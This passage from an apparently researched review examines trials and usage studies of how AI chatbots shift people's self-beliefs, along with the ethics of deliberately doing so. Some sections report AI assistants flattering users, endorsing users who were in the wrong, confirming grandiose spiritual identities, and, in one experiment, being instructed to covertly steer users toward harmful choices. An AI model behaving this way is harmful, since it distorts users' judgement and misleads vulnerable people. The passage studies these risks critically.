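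Among 1,922 users who rated their emotion before and after, 67.6% felt it less strongly afterwards, 24.6% reported no change and 7.8% felt it more strongly. Most of these increases were only one point out of ten. But all these people used the tool, so nobody knows how many would have felt better or worse after ten minutes without it. People tend to seek help when they feel particularly bad, and strong emotions often fade by themselves. This may partly explain why users who began with stronger emotions improved more.

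Dropout makes the figures harder to interpret. Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 64% left before the final survey. If the tool upset some of those who left, the 7.8% figure is too low.

Sharma and colleagues randomised users between versions of the tool, which gives better evidence about its design. Letting users ask for more specific suggestions increased the average fall in emotional intensity from 1.77 to 2.19 points. Definitions and examples of thinking traps made no significant difference, even to whether users thought they had learned the skill. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) reports an earlier trial on the same website, in which users preferred empathic or specific reframes but not highly positive ones. This fits the concern that sweeping compliments may be unhelpful to people who think badly of themselves.

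The tool sometimes repeated the user's harsh self-description. For example, it responded to the thought "I'm a failure" with a reframe that began by conceding that the user might be one. Users flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions as inappropriate, and the researchers found a few dozen that echoed the user's negativity in this way. None of the flagged suggestions mentioned suicide or self-harm, so a filter based only on dangerous words would have missed the replies most likely to confirm a damaging self-belief.

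Users aged 17 or under rated their reframes 2.87 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.19 for users overall. People who wrote about hopelessness rated theirs lower still, at 2.66. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the language was too complex for younger users, so they made the suggestions simpler and more casual. Helpfulness ratings rose by 14.4% among users aged 13 and 14. This is encouraging, but the ratings measure what the youngest users thought of the reframes, not changes in their beliefs or later distress.

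The gap between ages also does not show that the tool had less effect on adolescents. They might have rated any exercise lower, or been struggling more to begin with, and there was no untreated group of each age to check this.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a more recent trial, which included an untreated group. It tested overit, a chatbot that looks for a "limiting belief" behind a user's distress, such as "I'm not good enough". In about 20 minutes, the chatbot asks what happened, identifies the belief, weighs the evidence for it, explores other explanations, and helps the user put any new understanding into words. One call to the language model writes each reply, while another checks whether the conversation has reached milestones such as challenging the belief. The researchers separated these jobs because a model that has to both comfort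 and challenge users tends to only comfort them.

In one trial, 254 adults were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or only complete questionnaires. After seven days, distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points among chatbot users who answered the follow-up and by 3.7 points in the comparison group. The reported effect size of 0.70 is based on the spread of changes in scores, and using the spread of initial scores instead gives about 0.5. After about five weeks, the chatbot group's advantage had roughly halved, mainly because the comparison group continued to recover. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened without it, which would still be worthwhile.

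Menzel and colleagues did not measure the limiting belief before and after, so they cannot show that changing it relieved the distress. Participants who reported a sudden insight improved more, but they might have recovered faster anyway. Also, only the chatbot users saw a "recovery score" and had someone or something to tell their story to.

None of the characteristics the researchers had planned to test significantly changed the effect. In an unplanned analysis, they found a larger benefit among men, based on 21 who used the chatbot and 30 who did not. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, men had rated the reframes as less helpful than average. Both results could be true because the systems differ, but together they are a poor basis for recommending such chatbots to men in particular.

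### Therapy chatbots and the missing belief

Trials of therapy chatbots are larger and more common, but most measure symptoms rather than self-beliefs. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. Anxiety, scored from 0 to 21, fell by 2.2 points more with Kai than in either other group. Depression fell by 2.0 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, and well-being improved, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ.

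Kai's advantage on anxiety was the same over group therapy as over waiting, so group therapy evidently did no better for anxiety than waiting. This makes Kai's advantage over group therapy less impressive than it sounds. According to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, the lead researcher is also chief psychologist at Kai's maker, which is a reason to want an independent repetition.

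The main outcomes included no measure of how students saw themselves. Shoshani and colleagues reported that students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot used it more and improved more. The bond may have helped them improve, or they may have grown fond of the chatbot because they were getting better. To test whether this kind of therapy works partly by changing beliefs such as "I can't cope", researchers need to measure those beliefs midway through treatment, before symptoms improve.

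Two other trials did measure self-efficacy, and neither found evidence that a personalised chatbot raised it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked to a personalised chatbot over five sessions ended with about the same general self-efficacy as people who talked to a non-personalised one. In the Bloom trial, self-efficacy for exercise stayed the same with and without Beebo. Systems that target one belief directly may do better, as the humility conversation did.

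It is also unclear how much more a specialised system helps than an ordinary assistant. Kuta and colleagues (2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, with a general-purpose chatbot and with no treatment. Depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial had 147 participants across three groups and lasted three weeks, so it could have missed a useful benefit. However, a general-purpose chatbot is the right comparison for users who already have a free assistant on their phone.

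### How the trials compare

| Trial | People | Comparison condition | Last measurement | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore growth mindset lesson (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) | 383 | Usual classwork | 7 weeks | Separate analysis planned for pupils with elevated symptoms |
| Humility conversation (Mahjabin and Baten) | 400 | Unrelated AI conversation | 14 days after the conversation | Party and personality tested, none significant; reliable decline counted in both groups |
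| Bloom (Jörke and colleagues) | 54 | Same app without a language model | End of 4 weeks' use | Too few people to compare groups |
| Reframing tool (Sharma and colleagues) | 15,531 | Other versions of the tool | Straight after use | Results by age, sex, education, ethnicity and problem, with no untreated group |
| overit (Menzel and colleagues) | 254 | Questionnaires only | About 5 weeks | Planned moderators not significant; larger effect in men found afterwards |
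| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | 995 | Group therapy or waiting list | 3 months after the 12 weeks | Predictions registered for loneliness, social support, attachment and life events |

The largest study has the weakest comparison for judging whether its tool works at all, and the two with the strictest comparisons have only 54 and 400 participants. But a trial can be both large and rigorous. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI mental health app with 1,964 Mexican women. A trial of the humility conversation on that scale could test a few moderators properly.

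None of the six trials compared its system with the same message as plain text, so none can show that conversation itself helps. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) shows how to test this for beliefs about the world. It compared an AI conversation that challenged a conspiracy theory with an unrelated conversation and with a written list of information. In two experiments, the conversation lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the unrelated one, and by about 6 compared with the list. The same design would show whether the Bangalore chatbot does more than the printed booklet that all the pupils received at the end.

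The trials also followed people too briefly to judge a system that someone might use for years. The longest planned follow-up of a specific self-belief in a trial of an AI system is seven weeks, in the Bangalore trial. The National Study of Learning Mindsets, by comparison, measured grades at the end of the school year.

Researchers checked even less thoroughly for people who got worse. Sharma and colleagues counted users who felt worse but had no untreated group to compare them with. Menzel and colleagues reported how many people improved, but not how many deteriorated. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that the Kai trial recorded no serious adverse effects, but a student can become more ashamed or discouraged without having a serious adverse effect.

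Hennemann, Fähnrich and colleagues (*Generative AI versus human conversational agent for reducing procrastination*, 2025) asked participants in a small trial directly about unwanted effects. They found rather high rates whether the conversation partner was an AI system or a human. Neither was clearly better at reducing procrastination, so average scores alone would not have shown that many participants had experienced unwanted effects.

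## How ordinary assistants change self-beliefs without being designed to

People whom a trial assigns to "no treatment" may still talk to an ordinary assistant about themselves. Pupils in the comparison group of the National Study of Learning Mindsets, which ran in 2015–16, had no chatbot to ask about a bad mark, but many pupils would today. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults used AI daily. In the trial of overit, the breakup chatbot, some people in the questionnaires-only group may have told ChatGPT about the breakup instead.

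This can make a designed system look better or worse than it is. Suppose ordinary assistants praise pupils so freely that those who use them overestimate their next maths mark by six points, while other pupils predict theirs correctly. If half the comparison group uses such an assistant, the group will overestimate by three points on average. Suppose also that the growth lessons don't themselves improve accuracy, but pupils who take them stop using other assistants. The lessons will seem to cut overestimation by three points. The improvement is real, but it would disappear if the other assistants became less flattering. Useful lessons could also seem to do nothing if the comparison pupils were getting equally good advice elsewhere.

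A developer should therefore ask both groups, before and during the trial, how often they talk to other assistants and what they talk about. Only the answers from before the trial can serve as a moderator.

### Moving towards the chatbot's personality

An assistant may change how people see themselves without commenting on them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 American adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its default personality, for about nine minutes. They randomly assigned half to discuss personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to discuss impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular online.

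Before and after the conversation, participants rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. The researchers had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged its answers. For each person, they added up the gaps between the person's ratings and the model's averages. If a person rated a trait 60% and the model's average was 85%, that trait added 0.25 to the total.

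In the personal group, the average total fell from 4.19 to 3.83, so people's views of themselves moved towards the chatbot's ratings. In the impersonal group it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The shift was small even in the personal group, at less than two percentage points per trait. Li and colleagues report an effect size of 0.51 for all participants combined, but they divided by the spread of the changes, as Mahjabin and Baten did in the humility trial. Their figure for the personal group, based on the spread of the totals, is about 0.2.

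People in the personal group also became more alike, with the average gap between two participants falling from 5.32 to 5.07. This result is less certain than it looks because the researchers treated all 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people as separate observations. If the effect is real and accumulates, a popular assistant could make millions of people's views of themselves slightly more similar, but Li and colleagues measured only one conversation and did not follow up with participants.

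Pleasant conversation, rather than the chatbot's personality, may have moved people's self-ratings towards GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o rated itself highly on likeable traits, any chat that made people feel better about themselves would have had this effect. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to talk to a reserved chatbot, an outgoing one, or none.

Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. A developer who only asked users whether the assistant had changed them could therefore miss a shift like this. Such a shift could also happen in a system designed for something else. A constantly cheerful maths assistant might lead a shy pupil to feel more outgoing, and a trial that measured only growth mindset would not detect that change.

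### Flattery and being in the right

Researchers have studied flattery more than personality. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models, when asked for advice, endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

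Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of such replies, with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves more "in the right", by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the flattering version were 1.03 points surer that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Making the reply warmer, or telling people that a human had written it, made no detectable difference in the experiments that tested this.

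In the imagined disputes, the other reply told people that they were wrong, so the gap combines any confidence that flattery added with any that criticism removed. The live conversations are more realistic, but it is harder to tell whether people's beliefs became less accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have been right all along.

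Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report that flattery can affect people's broader beliefs about themselves, and not only whether they think they were right about one argument. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants had short conversations with chatbots about political issues such as gun control. The flattering chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average even on traits unrelated to politics, such as intelligence and empathy. In the first experiment, one chatbot validated participants' views, another challenged them, a third had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

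In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from one-sided facts. The facts did most to make people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. If self-beliefs work the same way, removing compliments from an assistant's replies would not be enough to prevent overconfidence, because the assistant could still mention only a pupil's right answers.

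### Experiments that found little or no change

A longer trial did not find the same effect on self-ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many about doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher compared with the average person than users of the neutral one did. The effect size was 0.06, and based on the reported p-value, an effect above about 0.17 is unlikely. Intellectual humility did not differ either.

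People given the flattering chatbot rated themselves higher compared with specific people in their lives (0.11), but chance could explain the difference. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). So flattery may have affected how people felt about others more than how they rated themselves.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, found that personalisation made no detectable difference to general self-efficacy. The 992 participants talked with an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version of the assistant received summaries of earlier conversations, another received a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third received no personal information. Compared with no personal information, the effect size for self-efficacy was −0.09 with conversation summaries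 and 0.00 with the questionnaire summary.

Every group in that study had an assistant, so the trial tested the effect of personalisation rather than the effect of talking to an AI system. If five days of advice had raised self-efficacy equally in all three groups, comparing them could not have shown it. This is plausible, because people in every group felt closer to the assistant and found it more competent as the days passed.

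The studies may also disagree about flattery partly because they used different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism in their study's imagined disputes. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did. This result weakens the earlier finding but does not overturn it, because blaming the other person is different from feeling in the right.

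Effects are also likely to be larger when the question closely matches the topic of the conversation. People who have just been told they handled an argument well may easily feel surer about that argument, but have much less reason to change their view of how well they cope with life in general. Timing may matter too. Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-ratings at the end of three weeks, when any boost from a single chat could have faded.

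These experiments give a developer good reason to expect ordinary assistants to cause small shifts in users' self-beliefs, mainly about whatever the user has just discussed, but little reason to assume that assistants transform how most people see themselves. None of the experiments was large enough to study a severe harm that affects one person in several thousand.

### What usage records reveal

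If a system seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such case. Among 100,000 users after release, there would be about 100 such cases, which companies can look for in records of real conversations.

The largest published search examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed them with software that classifies and summarises conversations, so the researchers did not have to read users' messages. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values, which they call "disempowerment potential". Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* classes this potential as severe when the AI's role has become so extensive that it fundamentally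 compromises the user's own judgement.

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted beliefs in one in 1,300 conversations and distorted actions in one in 6,000. The first rate implies about 1,150 such conversations in the sample. In some conversations, Claude endorsed users' claims to a grandiose spiritual identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted, and one user said, "it wasn't me". None of the trials described so far tested for either problem.

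The rates are much less informative than the examples. The figure of one in 1,300 covers distorted beliefs of all kinds, including conspiracy theories, so it is not the rate of grandiose self-beliefs. False alarms could also outnumber real cases, as with any automated rater. If the rater wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors would make up about two-thirds of all flagged conversations.

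A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are at risk. If these conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have about a one in seven chance of having at least one of this kind. If a few users had most of them, nearly everyone else would have none. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow a belief that grew over months of separate chats.

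Such records also cannot show that the assistant caused a belief, because some users will have arrived with it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with new Claude releases, but the researchers do not attribute it to the models, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason not to treat approval as evidence of benefit.

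OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* adds that 0.15% showed signs of emotional reliance on AI. At 900 million weekly users, these shares would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people.

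These figures do not show that ChatGPT made 630,000 people psychotic or manic. Some people in any group this large would be ill without it, and they may use a chatbot more when they are unwell or cannot sleep. OpenAI also acknowledges that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. Emotional reliance is not a self-belief, though it could accompany one, such as "I cannot cope alone."

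OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model led to 65% fewer replies that broke the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations. That is worthwhile if the standards are good. But the estimate covers only what the assistant wrote, and delusions among users could have fallen by more than 65%, by less, or not at all.

### What case reports can add

A clinician can learn far more from treating one person than a company's software can detect in one conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite Østergaard and colleagues (2025), who link long exchanges with AI systems to delusional beliefs and real-world harm. Such reports are useful mainly because they show the order in which events happened.

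A man might start by asking a chatbot about an idea in physics and, after three months of nightly conversations, believe he has been chosen to save humanity. With his permission, a psychiatrist could compare the chat logs with his medical history and his family's account. The comparison might show that he had stopped sleeping a week before the first grand claim, or that he had doubted the idea several times and the chatbot had talked him out of his doubts. The second finding would give a developer a specific kind of reply to search for and fix.

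One case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Mania can cause both grandiose beliefs and all-night conversations, so the conversations may be a symptom. Even if the user recovered after he stopped chatting, the recovery might be due to medication he started the same week.

Case reports cannot show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar cases go unreported. They also over-represent dramatic harm, since a man who announces that he will save humanity is more likely to reach a clinic than a student who slowly loses confidence in every decision. A system designed to teach people that their judgement is fallible might well cause the second kind of harm more often than the first.

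### Monitoring a designed system after release

The developer of a designed system knows which belief it is trying to change, so monitoring can start with how that change could go too far. For the maths assistant, warning signs would include pupils who blame themselves for every bad mark or drop a sensible plan for an unrealistic one. For a system that teaches intellectual humility, they would include users who stop trusting their own judgement and ask the assistant to decide for them. The developer also needs an open category for harms nobody predicted, such as the grandiose identities in the Claude records.

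Monitoring should follow users over time as well as scan single conversations. A pupil who writes something like "I should have worked harder" every week for a term may be a cause for concern, even though writing it once is not. Following users over time requires the developer to link each person's conversations, which is more intrusive than Anthropic's method. Users, and the parents of users who are children, should know about this before they sign up.

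Conversation logs don't show what happens to people after they stop using the system, so the developer should survey a random sample of everyone who ever started, including those who stopped after a day. The survey should ask about the targeted belief, confidence in making decisions, and self-blame. Teachers, relatives and clinicians also need a way to report suspected harm. When they do, the developer should keep the relevant logs, with the user's consent, and a record of which model version produced the replies.

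Testing whether the system causes a harm requires a comparison group that doesn't use it. A developer could release the system in stages, randomly choose which schools get it first, and use the schools still waiting as the comparison group. Those schools would have no conversations to scan, so the outcomes would have to come from sources that cover both groups equally, such as surveys, test results and attendance.

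The effect of an update is easier to test. If the developer randomly gives half the users a new model version and leaves the rest on the old one, the same software can scan both groups' conversations for warning signs. A difference in the rate of warning signs would be good evidence that the update caused it, provided the software recognises them equally well in both versions' conversations. Anthropic's records could not provide this comparison for the rise after May 2025. Rare harms still require many users to detect, with about 23,500 people needed on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one user in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

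A small developer will never have enough data for statistical significance, so it should not wait for it before acting on a severe case. Before release, it should decide which confirmed harms would stop new sign-ups at once and which would only prompt an investigation. It should also choose who can order a stop, preferably someone whose pay does not depend on the number of users. Returning to the previous version is often the quickest remedy, so the developer should keep that version available. But withdrawing the assistant, even when justified, could hurt users who have come to rely on it, so the plan should include someone for them to talk to.

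## When it is legitimate to change someone's self-beliefs for their good

Suppose the maths assistant does well on every test described so far. The growth lessons raise marks, and the developer finds no group of pupils harmed by them. A parent could still object that a company had set out to change their child's self-beliefs without asking anyone.

Herold (2018), in *Pearson Tests Growth-Mindset Messages in Software*, reports a similar case among American college students. The publisher Pearson tested psychological messages in programming software with more than 9,000 students at 165 colleges and universities. One growth mindset message began, "No one is born a great programmer." Pearson randomly chose which colleges got which version, without asking the colleges or the students for consent. Students who saw the growth mindset messages tried fewer problems than students who saw no messages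 (174 compared with 212), but completed more of the problems they started. Differences in how instructors used the software may explain part of the gap.

Pearson replied that this was a minor product update, that it had collected no personally identifiable information, and that federal guidelines do not require consent for research on normal educational practice. The experiment was not unusual, as Reich (2018) points out in *Five Answers About EdTech Experiments*, since Khan Academy ran a similar one with over 250,000 students in 2013. A Pearson vice president added that the company could have released the messages without studying them at all. This is a good defence of running a trial. It would be strange if a company needed permission to test a message but not to send it to everybody untested, so if consent matters here, the reason must be that the messages influence students, whether or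 not anyone measures the effect.

### The argument for benevolent persuasion

Teachers and therapists try to change self-beliefs all the time, and most people want them to. In *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, Tillson (2018) distinguishes influence over what pupils do from influence over the kind of person they are, and suggests that shaping the person seems to be the point of schooling. A teacher who tells a discouraged pupil that equations get easier with practice has done nothing wrong, and it is hard to see why a developer would do wrong by having an assistant say the same thing.

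Developers also cannot avoid influencing how users see themselves. Any reply to "I am just bad at maths" may affect the user's self-beliefs, and so may a refusal to answer. Ordinary assistants shift self-beliefs without anyone intending it. A developer who chooses the effect and tests it arguably acts more responsibly than one who leaves it to chance.

This argument shows that it is sometimes legitimate to try to change another person's self-beliefs, but not that a developer may do whatever a teacher may. Pupils know that their teacher is trying to shape them, and their parents can complain to the head teacher. A therapist's clients have usually asked for help with a particular problem. A teacher with a mistaken theory of ability misleads perhaps 30 pupils a year, most of whom have other teachers who disagree, while a developer can spread the same theory to millions of people with one line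 of instructions. Even if some influence is unavoidable, a developer can limit how much an assistant has. For example, the assistant may have to respond when a user mentions their ability, but it does not have to bring the subject up again every evening.

### Objections to influencing people for their own good

Some critics object to influence that people cannot see. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. People who do not notice an influence cannot examine or resist it, so they act on reasons they never had the chance to accept. This objection applies even when the intentions are good, because a pupil who becomes more confident through a hidden technique has still lost the chance to judge it.

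In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that the wrong in manipulation is trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. An example is making a friend feel guilty about something you know was not their fault, which can be done openly. On Noggle's account, a developer who has an assistant call every pupil gifted, knowing that this is false, acts wrongly. The account gives much less reason to object to a developer who quietly replaces what they sincerely consider a user's false belief with one they consider true, though critics of hidden influence would still find this troubling.

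A further objection concerns epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what people hear or how they reason, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991 and defended some cases, such as judges who keep misleading evidence from a jury. But a conversation with an assistant lacks the safeguards of a trial, which has lawyers for both sides and a right of appeal. The danger is greatest in a system that teaches people to doubt their own judgement, because its developer could treat a user's disagreement as a sign that they need more lessons. Ross's "Growth Mindset Coach" has a similar flaw, because it would redirect a fixed-mindset statement even if the pupil's marks supported it.

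These objections suggest four conditions for a system designed to change self-beliefs. Users should know which belief it aims to change, agree to that aim, hear nothing false, and be able to stop or undo the influence. Ordinary schooling does not meet all four, since pupils rarely agree to their lessons and cannot leave. A developer has good reason to meet a stricter standard than schools do, because it knows its users less well than a teacher knows pupils and is less directly accountable to them. Developers can also test whether a system meets each condition.

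### Whether the aim has to stay hidden

The best-known psychological programmes for students would fail the condition that users know the aim. Yeager and Walton (2011) reviewed several of them and called them "stealthy". In one, students thought they were answering a survey. In others, they wrote letters of advice to younger students without being told that the message was meant to persuade them. Yeager and Walton suggest that this indirectness may make the programmes more effective because students do not feel controlled and so resist less. It may also let students take credit for their success and keep them from concluding that someone expects them to fail.

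If a system can change users' self-beliefs only when they don't know that is its purpose, its developer must choose between being honest with them and making the system work. The main evidence on this comes from research on self-affirmation, in which people reflect on their values. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman, 2009) describes an experiment with 91 passengers on a train to a San Francisco Giants baseball game. They read an article criticising the team's star player and rated it, with higher scores showing more openness to the criticism. Passengers who had first written about their most important value averaged 5.12 out of 9, and those who had written about an unimportant value averaged 4.21. A third group wrote about their most important value beneath a notice that the exercise was "designed to make you feel better about yourself". They averaged 4.75, which did not differ reliably from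 the average of either other group.

In another of Sherman's experiments, 83 students compared their own health risks with those of an average student. People tend to rate themselves as safer than average, and this bias averaged 0.83 points in the group that did no self-affirmation exercise. It was 0.49 after an ordinary self-affirmation exercise, but 1.04 when the researchers had said they were studying how the exercise might influence health beliefs. Sherman's planned comparison, which combined the four groups into two pairs, was statistically significant, but the difference between 0.49 and 1.04 alone is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. The researchers also told students only that there might be a link, not what the exercise was for, which is closer to a suspicious hint than to an honest explanation.

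Telling people the aim of an exercise may be less of a problem if they can choose whether or how to do it. Silverman, Logel and Cohen (2013), in *Self-affirmation as a deliberate coping strategy*, again found that self-affirmation stopped helping people who had learned of its benefits and then had to do it. In two experiments, the benefit returned when informed participants could choose whether to do the exercise, or just which value to write about. In the University of Colorado article *Unless it's coerced, self-affirmation actually works*, Evans quotes Silverman's explanation that people ordered to do something for their own good may think, "I didn't think I was worried, but maybe I was".

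These experiments are some evidence against the claim that such programmes work only on people who do not notice the aim. The damage seems to come from announcing the aim and also making people take part, roughly as when a teacher tells a class that everyone must now do a confidence exercise. But self-affirmation has not helped in every trial; it did not help applicants for social assistance in the Dutch one. It is also a different exercise from a growth lesson.

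### Two experiments on disclosure by AI systems

Two studies from late 2026 tested disclosure in conversations with AI systems and seem to disagree. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), each participant named a conspiracy theory, and an AI model argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 points among 132 people told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

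Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions when they asked about managing money. Some participants got a warning after the third reply. From then on, they saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic and could open an explanation of the tactic and its aim. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

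The results are consistent because the researchers disclosed different things about different kinds of persuasion. Costello and colleagues revealed only that the AI was meant to persuade, which does not make its evidence against a conspiracy theory any weaker. Smith and colleagues exposed flattery, false urgency and a motive that conflicted with the user's interests. A person who sees through flattery has no reason left to believe the conclusion. Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell by only 3.8 points when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, which supports this explanation.

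Disclosure may still have weakened the effect of the evidence somewhat. Costello and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. They would probably have detected a 78% reduction, like the one warnings caused in the other study, because it would have been about 8.5 points. The 78% may be too high, because participants who keep seeing the word "manipulation" can tell how the researchers expect them to respond.

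A growth lesson falls between these cases. It contains evidence about learning and the brain, but also relies on admired role models and on getting pupils to persuade themselves. A developer can test how much the lesson's effect depends on secrecy by randomly assigning some users to see a plain statement such as "These lessons try to convince you that your maths ability can grow". The other users would not see it, so everyone would first have to agree that the researchers might withhold some details until the end. If disclosure truly made no difference, the test would need about 1,570 users in each group to rule out a loss of more than 0.10 standard deviations. If most of the benefit disappears when users know the aim, the developer should change the lessons rather than hide the aim.

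A statement of an assistant's aim does not inform users who never read it. Before revealing the chatbot's aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what it had been trying to achieve. A developer could ask users the same question after a month. If most pupils answer "teach me fractions", they do not know that the assistant is also trying to change how they see themselves.

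Developers should not rely on an automated detector for this check. When Smith and colleagues had a language model label manipulative tactics from the conversation alone, its labels hardly matched those of human raters, and two human raters agreed with each other only moderately. The labels in the experiment were usable because they came from the chatbot's plan for each reply, which the researchers could see.

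### Whether users really agreed

In experiments by Silverman and colleagues, even an incidental choice seemed to help, so a developer might be tempted to offer a trivial one, such as the colour of the lesson's background. That might make the lessons more effective, but it wouldn't give users any say in whether an assistant should work on their self-beliefs. For users to consent, they have to be able to choose the same maths help without the growth lessons.

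The developer can test how far users' choices reflect their wishes by varying the default. Suppose 85% of users keep the growth lessons when they are on by default, but only 30% choose them when both options appear side by side. About two-thirds of those who keep the lessons probably would not have chosen them, so keeping the default is poor evidence that a user agrees to the lessons.

Asking users afterwards whether they are glad they took part is useful, but a system that changes people's views of themselves may also change the standard by which they judge it. If an assistant persuades someone to distrust their own judgement, for example, they might approve of the assistant for that reason. The developer should therefore also describe the system, including its methods and known risks, to similar people who have never used it, and ask whether they would accept it.

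A full explanation afterwards can still reveal a problem. When Smith and colleagues told participants what the chatbot had been trying to do, both groups lowered their ratings of its advice, even though one group had been reading warnings throughout. If users of a system meant to help them reacted this way when they learned how it worked, the developer would have good reason to doubt their earlier consent.

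### How users see a rewritten self

People can agree to an exercise and still feel that the result is not theirs. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each story in the first person from a more constructive point of view. Negative emotion fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. Participants felt that the new version was closer to the person they wanted to be, by 0.61 points, but less true to who they currently were, by 1.29 points. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points.

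Some of that loss is unsurprising, since a text would feel less like one's own after anyone rewrote it. The study also had no comparison group, so the improvement in mood might have come from writing the story or from time passing. The interviews are more informative. One participant said that reading the new version aloud sounded like a promise to act. Another, whose visa problems prevented a family visit, called the suggestion to find ways to stay connected "empty talk". A third found the text so positive that it was "making my dark side seem even darker".

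Participants' responses suggest a way to let users keep some control. One participant softened a sentence about committing to embrace their identity because it sounded more certain than they felt. Another said they would reject a single fixed solution but would be more receptive to several options. A developer could randomly assign users to receive either one finished account of themselves or several drafts they can edit, then measure how much users feel the account is their own, how accurate it is, and their mood. The study had 28 participants, none of whom reported a current mental health diagnosis, so it cannot show what share of users would want an assistant to do this, or how people in distress would feel about it.

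### Is "your ability can grow" an honest message?

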